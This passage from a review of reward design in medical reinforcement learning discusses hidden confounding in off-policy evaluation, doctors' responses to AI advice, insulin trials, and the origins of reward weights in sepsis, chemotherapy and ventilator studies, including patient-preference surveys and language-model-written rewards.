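### How far a hidden factor can mislead

*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulated patients whose records omitted whether they had diabetes, although diabetes affected both their treatment and their outcomes. The new policy had a true value of about −2.28, worse than the doctors' −1.80. A standard estimator that ignored the hidden factor rated the new policy as better than the doctors' every time. Its estimates also varied little, so repeating the analysis would have increased confidence in the wrong answer. The paper's method allowed for the hidden factor and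 was approximately unbiased, but its estimates varied widely.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) calculates how wrong an estimate could be. It describes hidden confounding with a number, Γ. If two patients have identical records, hidden differences can multiply the odds of receiving a treatment by at most Γ, so a Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding.

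Even a small Γ can badly bias an estimate when there are many decisions. In a version of their example, half of patients are robust and survive, half are frail and die, and the drug has no effect. Doctors can tell which patients are robust, but this isn't recorded. At each step, they treat 59% of robust patients and 41% of frail ones, so Γ is 2. Among patients treated at every step, 85% are robust after five steps and 97% after ten. After ten steps, an off-policy estimate would therefore give 97% survival for always treating and 3% for never treating, though the true figure for both is 50%. Data from more patients would not remove this bias.

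The method becomes more useful if hidden factors affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues apply it to the decision to give antibiotics when a patient arrives, at which point doctors may notice another illness that nobody records. They assume that later decisions depend only on recorded measurements.

Suppose half of a group of similar patients receive antibiotics and 80% of them survive, compared with 60% of the others. We can't tell from the records how the untreated patients would have done with antibiotics. With Γ = 2, their odds of survival with antibiotics could be as low as half those of the treated patients, 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which means 67% would survive. If everyone received antibiotics, survival would be at least 73%, the average of 80% and 67%. By the same reasoning, survival would be at most 67.5% if nobody received them.

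| Γ | Lowest survival if all receive antibiotics | Highest survival if none do | Conclusion holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| 2 | 73% | 67.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 69% | 71% | No |

The conclusion fails when Γ exceeds about 2.7. A cruder bound divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative return by Γ. With +1 for survival, −1 for death and Γ = 2, this bound lowers the value of giving everyone antibiotics from 0.6 to 0, the value if only half survived. It is so pessimistic because it also adjusts the outcomes of patients who received antibiotics, even though the records already contain those outcomes.

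In a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient, Namkoong and colleagues set the true Γ for the first decision at 5. Immediate antibiotics still came out ahead up to a Γ of 5.6 under their method, but only up to 1.75 under the cruder bound. A hidden factor would therefore have to multiply the odds of receiving antibiotics by more than 5.6 to overturn the conclusion.

That figure describes simulated patients and doesn't show whether the AI Clinician's doses are safe. Intensive care doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors repeatedly and can see how a patient looks each time, so hidden factors probably affect many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues consider off-policy estimates almost always unreliable when that happens. They also found that estimation became difficult beyond ten steps even when only one decision was confounded, and the AI Clinician's average course is longer than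 that.

### Doctors who see the advice

A recommendation affects a patient only if a doctor acts on it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for patients described on a screen. Seeing an AI recommendation significantly shifted the doses they chose. Adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect, and doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness did not predict whether it had influenced them.

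In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians used a system that gave sepsis recommendations for real cases. They often accepted part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluid but wait before starting the vasopressor. Patients would then receive a mixture of the system's policy and the doctor's, so an estimate that assumes full compliance would not describe their treatment.

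The AI Clinician's developers have registered prospective studies of it. In shadow mode, the system makes recommendations for current patients without showing them to doctors, while in a bedside study doctors see the recommendations. Shadow mode can show whether the software works with live data and how often it recommends a dose that doctors consider dangerous, but not whether following its advice would save lives, because the patients still receive their usual treatment.

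### Insulin trials in people

Researchers have tested learned insulin policies in patients, though in small trials. Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a policy on 16 hospital patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and none had severe low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, and people admitted with high glucose often improve as staff adjust their insulin and meals, so some of the fall might have happened without the policy.

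*Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises in type 1 diabetes* (Jafar et al., 2024) followed 15 adults who injected insulin several times a day. Over 16 weeks, a reinforcement learning system learned how much to change each person's dose for fatty meals and for meals before exercise. The share of time with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from about 5% to under 2% after both kinds of meal. This trial also compared participants with their own earlier results, and it mainly tested whether the approach was feasible.

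Both trials measured glucose, which is more informative for a patient than a total reward. Neither tested whether an off-policy estimate made beforehand matched the patients' results, and no published trial appears to have done so for any of the sepsis, chemotherapy or insulin policies covered here.

Work on insulin dosing has advanced further than work on chemotherapy or sepsis, partly because insulin's effects appear quickly. A sensor shows within hours whether a dose was too high, and the system can change the next one. Patients already use pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low, and doctors broadly agree on a target range. The standard simulator also represents well-studied physiology, whereas many chemotherapy policies learned from invented tumours. A chemotherapy trial may need months or years to show whether a schedule helped, and a harmful dose is much harder to correct. In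 sepsis, a patient can die despite good treatment, so one outcome is weak evidence about the dose.

This affects how many patients a trial needs. If the change in glucose varies between patients with a standard deviation of 54 mg/dL, about a dozen patients are enough to detect an average fall of 45 mg/dL. A trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in sepsis mortality from 22% to 20%. But a trial to check the AI Clinician's original score could be much smaller. Without discounting, its estimated values imply a drop from 22% to 8%, which a trial could detect with about 100 patients in each group.

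## Who chooses the weights

The papers usually show who chose each trade-off in the preceding sections, but they give much less explanation of the reasons for the numbers.

### Where the published numbers came from

| Reward | Origin of the numbers |
|---|---|
| AI Clinician, sepsis | The team's view that survival is what matters to patients |
| Raghu and colleagues, sepsis | The team tried several sets and kept one, which later papers copied |
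| Zhao and colleagues, chemotherapy | The team penalised death heavily because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials, but didn't justify the exact values |
| Kidane and colleagues, chemotherapy | Earlier studies |
| Kovatchev's curve, insulin | Constants that make both ends of the target range equally risky |
| Zhu and colleagues, insulin | The version with the most time in range in simulation |
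| Romero-Hernández and Camara, pain | Settings that best fitted held-out records |
| *medDreamer*, sepsis | Clinicians, but the paper doesn't print the values |

Doctors co-wrote several of these papers, so engineers did not choose the weights alone. But none of the papers justifies its weights with measurements of what patients would accept. The Bottom Line similarly criticizes the vasopressin study's values as arbitrary and unconnected to patients' preferences.

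*medR* calls the choice of weights in earlier work largely ad hoc, but one of its own comparison rewards has the same problem. Papers on sepsis and ventilators had used +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the *medR* team used the same values for dialysis because it found no precedent there. The choice of values doesn't matter when survival is the only outcome. But the team also added the ±100 to a step reward based on kidney function, so values taken from the sepsis and ventilator papers determined how much kidney function counted relative to a death.

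Tuning the weights until the policy looks sensible has some justification, because a doctor who can't say how many points of organ failure equal a death may still recognise a reckless dose. But "sensible" tends to mean close to current practice, and when it does, the designer is taking the values from what doctors already do.

### Inferring values from what doctors did

Inverse reinforcement learning openly infers the weights from doctors' choices. It looks for a reward under which the recorded treatment would score well. The high dose of the invented drug from the first section adds 5 percentage points of survival and 30 of toxicity. If doctors keep choosing the low dose, a case of toxicity must count for more than a sixth as much as a death (5/30). If the same doctors readily give another drug that adds 5 points of survival and 20 of toxicity, a case of toxicity must count for less than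 a quarter as much as a death (5/20). Enough choices like these would narrow the range further.

The calculation assumes that doctors know the true effects. If they wrongly believed that the high dose added 50 points of toxicity, their refusal would show only that toxicity counts for more than a tenth as much as death. Treatment records alone can't separate what doctors value from what they believe.

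*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* treats doctors' decisions as a noisy substitute for patients' preferences, assuming that doctors try to do what is best for each patient. It mainly covers a single choice between two treatments with two outcomes. Tan and colleagues object that classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes nearly optimal treatment, which is doubtful when doctors' expertise and hospitals' protocols vary.

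Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, use past treatment to check a designer's weights rather than to derive them. They call a reward admissible if its best policy earns a total reasonably close to the doctors' total under the same reward, and if the records contain enough treatment similar to that policy's to estimate its value with confidence. If the proposed weights don't meet both conditions, the method searches for the nearest weights that do.

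In a simulated HIV task, a designer gave virus level, immune cells and drug use a weight of one third each. The method changed the weights to 0.11, 0.57 and 0.32 (ignoring signs), close to the true weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The simulated treatment records were a good guide to the true weights because they came from a policy trained on the true reward, with some random variation.

Real doctors may be a worse guide. Prasad and colleagues also studied when to take patients off ventilators, using 6,883 admissions that all ended in successful discharge. Their reward penalizes more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reinserting the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator.

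| Penalties the designer proposed | Adjusted weight on long ventilation | Adjusted weight on reinsertion | Adjusted weight on abnormal signs | Effective sample size before adjustment | Effective sample size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Reinsertion only | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Abnormal signs only | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 113.1 | 119.1 |
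| All three equally | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 79.9 | 95.6 |

The admissible weights clustered on abnormal vital signs, which favours keeping patients on the ventilator. Prasad and colleagues say this may reveal a bias in the doctors' behaviour, since doctors tend to be cautious about removing ventilators and so lengthen stays. Such bias is the main objection to taking values from past practice. A hospital might want a weaning system because it suspects that doctors wait too long, but the tests favour rewards under which doctors do not wait too long. The designer can loosen the tests when doctors are badly biased, as Prasad and colleagues suggest, but would need some other standard to recognise the bias.

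The method is more convincing as a way to catch omissions. The designer in the first row forgot about reinsertion, and the adjustment added a small penalty for it. If "minimum" in the printed formula is a misprint for "maximum", the 58th hour on the ventilator subtracts about 0.62 points, nearly five times as much as an hour off the ventilator before a reinsertion. In the third row the weight on reinsertion is negative, so the penalty becomes a small bonus. Doctors would not endorse that, so the procedure can evidently still produce a wrong reward.

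### What patients say they would accept

Patients can weigh the harms of treatment against its benefits very differently from their doctors. In 1990 Maurice Slevin and colleagues reported in the *British Medical Journal* that cancer patients were much more willing than doctors, nurses and the general public to accept intensive chemotherapy for a small chance of benefit.

In a 1998 study in the same journal, Gerard Silvestri and colleagues asked 81 people who had already had chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer how much extra survival would make its side effects acceptable. The median patient wanted at least 4.5 more months of life to accept mild toxicity and 9 months to accept severe toxicity. A designer could use the 4.5-month difference between these thresholds in a chemotherapy reward. But some patients would have accepted treatment for one extra week, and others would have refused it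 even for two years. Only 22% chose chemotherapy for three more months of life, while 68% chose it if it substantially relieved their symptoms without prolonging life. The 2009 chemotherapy reward has no term for symptoms apart from toxicity.

Such answers can reflect mistaken beliefs about treatment as well as patients' values. The review *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* found that patients tended to overestimate the benefits of chemotherapy, and that those receiving it often believed it had to hurt to work. In one study it covers, only a third of patients recognised that their chemotherapy offered no chance of cure. A patient who accepts severe side effects may therefore be expecting too much from the drug. Inferences from doctors' choices confuse values and beliefs in the same way. Interviewers can reduce this confusion by stating the benefit in the question,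 as Silvestri's team did.

*Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) notes that presenting the same information differently can change which treatment people say they prefer. It also cites a study in which 80% of people's stated preferences matched the preferences revealed by their choices. Even with this fairly good agreement, weights based on stated preferences would be wrong for one patient in five.

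Asking a more convenient group instead is risky. *Views on life and death of physicians, nurses, cancer patients*, a Japanese survey, found that doctors, nurses and cancer patients each differed from the general population in their attitudes to death, even after adjustment for age and sex. The survey didn't cover treatment trade-offs, and only 35% of the doctors replied.

### Turning answers into treatment rules

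Butler and colleagues showed in 2018 how to use patients' answers to choose between two treatments. A statistical model estimates each patient's hidden priorities from a questionnaire, and the rule then recommends the treatment with the best expected result under those priorities. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to several stages and more than two treatments. At each stage, the patient's score is

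score = w × efficacy + (1 − w) × freedom from toxicity

A patient with a w of 0.8 cares four times as much about efficacy as about avoiding toxicity. The estimate of w can change from one stage to the next. Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy at a city university who accepts a higher risk of seizures and gives up driving in order to think clearly. After moving to the suburbs, the same student might prefer stronger drugs in order to drive.

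*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar method in simulated trials of 600 patients each, modelled on BEST, a trial of treatments for chronic back pain. Patients in BEST make 12 choices between pairs of scenarios, rank three outcomes and rate their satisfaction with treatment. The table shows how much each rule improved on the trial's own treatment assignments, scored on a ten-point scale according to each simulated patient's true priorities.

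| Basis of the rule | Two decisions, conflicting outcomes | Two decisions, no conflict | Eight decisions, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True priorities | 0.190 | 1.253 | 1.302 |
| Priorities estimated from answers | 0.177 | 1.166 | 1.253 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 0.171 | 1.147 | 1.207 |
| Last satisfaction rating | 0.116 | 0.673 | 0.506 |

Equal weights did almost as well as individual ones. In the first column, equal weights achieved 90% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of patients' priorities, and the questionnaires recovered only about a third of the remaining 10%. With eight decisions, and so more rounds of questions, the questionnaires recovered about half of what equal weights missed. Results varied much more between simulated trials than between the two methods.

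The simulated patients answered according to the kind of model the method assumes, which real patients may not do. When Zitovsky and colleagues gave the method a wrong assumption about how priorities vary between people, it fell further behind the rule that used true priorities. With 4,800 patients, the rule based on satisfaction scored higher (0.341) than the rule that used true priorities (0.303), which is hard to explain.

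Patients may also answer strategically. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) studies people who know how treatments will be assigned before they state a preference. Someone who wants the stronger drug could claim not to mind side effects at all. That may get the patient the right drug, but it would mislead researchers who used the answers to set weights for other people.

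### Limits from professional bodies and regulators

Professional bodies usually publish limits instead of weights. An international panel agreed in 2019 that most adults with diabetes should keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 70% of the time, with less than 4% of the time below 70 and less than 1% below 54. For older people and others at high risk, the panel lowered the limit on time below 70 from 4% to 1%, or from about an hour a day to about 15 minutes. It also lowered their target for time in range from 70% to 50%, accepting much more high glucose in return for fewer lows.

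The designer of an insulin-dosing system could adopt these limits as constraints and cite a public source for them. They would be easier to defend than the constants in a risk curve and already differ between groups of patients, but they come from an expert panel rather than a survey of patients.

Early cancer trials traditionally looked for the highest tolerable dose, on the assumption that more drug works better. The US Food and Drug Administration has challenged the value judgement in this approach. Since 2021 its Project Optimus has pressed companies to compare several doses and to consider how well patients tolerate them over time. This would be an argument against a reward that gives points for the amount of drug delivered, as Eastman and colleagues' does. The agency doesn't specify how much efficacy justifies a given side effect, though, so the company and its reviewers still have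 to judge each case.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used patients' stated trade-offs in at least one decision. In 2015 it approved an implanted device for obesity that had missed its main target for weight loss, partly because a survey showed that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss they could expect. That set a precedent for using such surveys to judge a treatment, but approval only makes a device available to people who want it, whereas a dosing system's reward affects every patient whose dose it recommends.

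### Rewards written or learned by language models

*medR* has a language model write the reward. The model reads summary statistics about the patients and repeatedly picks the most important measurements, and the researchers keep those it picks most often. Clinicians check these measurements and the model's reasons for choosing them. The model then writes many candidate reward functions in code. The researchers score each candidate by how well its totals track three things: survival and stable organ function, recent rather than outdated measurements, and improvement achieved with little drug. They choose the candidate that comes closest to the best score on all three, so someone still had to decide how to balance them. *medR* describes no clinical check of the numbers in the code.

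The sample reward for sepsis averages ratings of six measurements, such as lactate and blood pressure, with less weight on older readings. It subtracts 0.25 points for an hour on the highest band of vasopressors, the same as for an hour on the highest band of fluids.

The general formula also lacks a separate reward for survival. It consists of a potential-based term and a penalty for giving drugs. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based terms can't change which policy is best if the final state has a potential of zero. In that case, the drug penalty alone would determine the best policy, which would be to give no drugs.

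If the final state counts, the sample code rewards the policy only weakly for leaving the patient healthy. The potential halves every 48 hours. With γ = 0.99, perfect measurements at the end of a 72-hour record are worth only about 0.17 points when discounted to the start. A single early hour in the highest vasopressor band loses more than that, if the code subtracts the drug penalty in full as the prompt specifies.

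The *medR* policies tended to give lower doses than policies trained on handwritten rewards, which the team counts as an advantage. The learning algorithm favours treatments that resemble those in the records, and this may have kept the policies from withholding drugs altogether. In the sepsis comparison described earlier, the best *medR* policy scored −12.4, barely above the −13.1 of the policy trained on organ-failure scores. The intervals for the two policies overlap, and the existing organ-failure reward produced nearly all of the improvement over doctors. The comparison is also a weak test of whether the model had chosen good values, because another language model wrote the reward used for scoring.

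Tan and colleagues used a language model to grade patients' courses instead. It read discharge summaries and gave each a score from 1 to 5:

- 1: death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed
- 2: death after a long or largely irreversible illness
- 3: survival with severe lasting harm, such as new dependence on dialysis
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

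A second network then learned a reward that gives higher totals to patients with higher scores. Unlike the AI Clinician's reward, this one distinguishes a survivor who goes home well from one who leaves on dialysis.

The scale itself contains value judgements. The network is trained to give a larger gap in reward when two scores are further apart, with all steps treated as equal, so the step from a slow death to survival on dialysis counts as much as the step from partial to good recovery. The scale also ranks a slow death above a sudden one. This makes sense for grading the quality of treatment, but some patients would much rather die quickly than after weeks on a ventilator.

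Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries. Their agreement with the model was almost as high as their agreement with each other (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model therefore applies the scale much as doctors do, but this doesn't show that patients would choose the same scale. The summaries are also doctors' accounts of what happened. In the Boston data, patients whose treatment was closer to the resulting policy also received less fluid and vasopressor. The associations were similar but weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

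*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* adds a reward for decisions that are easy to defend. Two programs select facts about the patient to support competing doses, and a network trained to imitate a human judge picks the winner. The designer must also choose a coefficient that sets how much winning counts relative to the patient's outcome.

### Publishing rewards as research

*Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is what holds reinforcement learning back in medicine. Games come with a score, but in healthcare someone has to construct and check one. The paper calls for researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs, and to get credit for them as research in their own right.

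There is a strong case for publishing the reward in its own paper. Readers can't work out the trade-offs in *medDreamer* because its weights are missing, and the main OVISS article puts its weights in a supplement. Misprints in the insulin curves spread partly because nobody treated the formula as a result worth checking. A paper devoted to the reward would have room to state its trade-offs in plain terms, such as how many deaths count as much as one case of kidney failure, and to explain who agreed to them.

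A benchmark could show that a reward favours early death, or that doubling one weight changes half of the recommended doses. But it could not determine how bad dialysis is compared with death unless its designers had already included that judgement in the scoring.

### One weighting for everyone, or one for each patient

Using the same weights for every patient has practical advantages. Outsiders can check a single set of numbers, doctors can learn how the system tends to behave, and two patients in the same condition get the same advice. Hospital databases also contain many records of doses and blood tests but rarely record what each patient thought about dialysis, so researchers can seldom learn individual weights from them.

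The lung cancer interviews show how shared weights can conflict with patients' preferences. A rule based on the median answer would recommend a severely toxic drug to everyone who stood to gain nine months, although about half of the patients wanted a larger gain. In the back pain simulations, however, equal weights reduced the benefit only slightly. Individual weights are most useful when priorities vary widely and the treatments differ in what they do best, as in the simulations by Laber and colleagues, where a rule with the wrong fixed weights could do very badly. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (Bakoyannis, 2023) offers a method for one such choice, between longer life and better quality of life.

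Many patients also want a say. *Assessing patients' needs and preferences in the management of advanced colorectal cancer* cites a study of hospital patients with advanced cancer, in which 9% wanted to make treatment decisions mainly by themselves and 79% wanted to make them with their doctor. A system with fixed weights can still inform those shared decisions, as long as the doctor knows the weights. Patients who take insulin can also adjust the system itself over months, as in the method that learns from feedback they draw on a chart.

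Someone in septic shock can do neither, so the hospital needs default weights, and those will depend on whom it asks. Slevin's findings suggest that healthy people may be less willing than patients to accept harsh treatment for a small chance of benefit. People who have survived intensive care know what it is like, but they can't speak for those who died, and some will have grown used to disabilities they once dreaded. Relatives know the patient but have to answer under great strain.

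A hospital could survey all three groups and run the system with the range of their answers. If the recommended dose stayed the same, nobody would need to settle the disagreement. If it changed, the doctor could ask the family one concrete question early on, such as whether the patient would accept long-term dialysis for a better chance of survival, and use the answer to set the weights for the rest of the stay.
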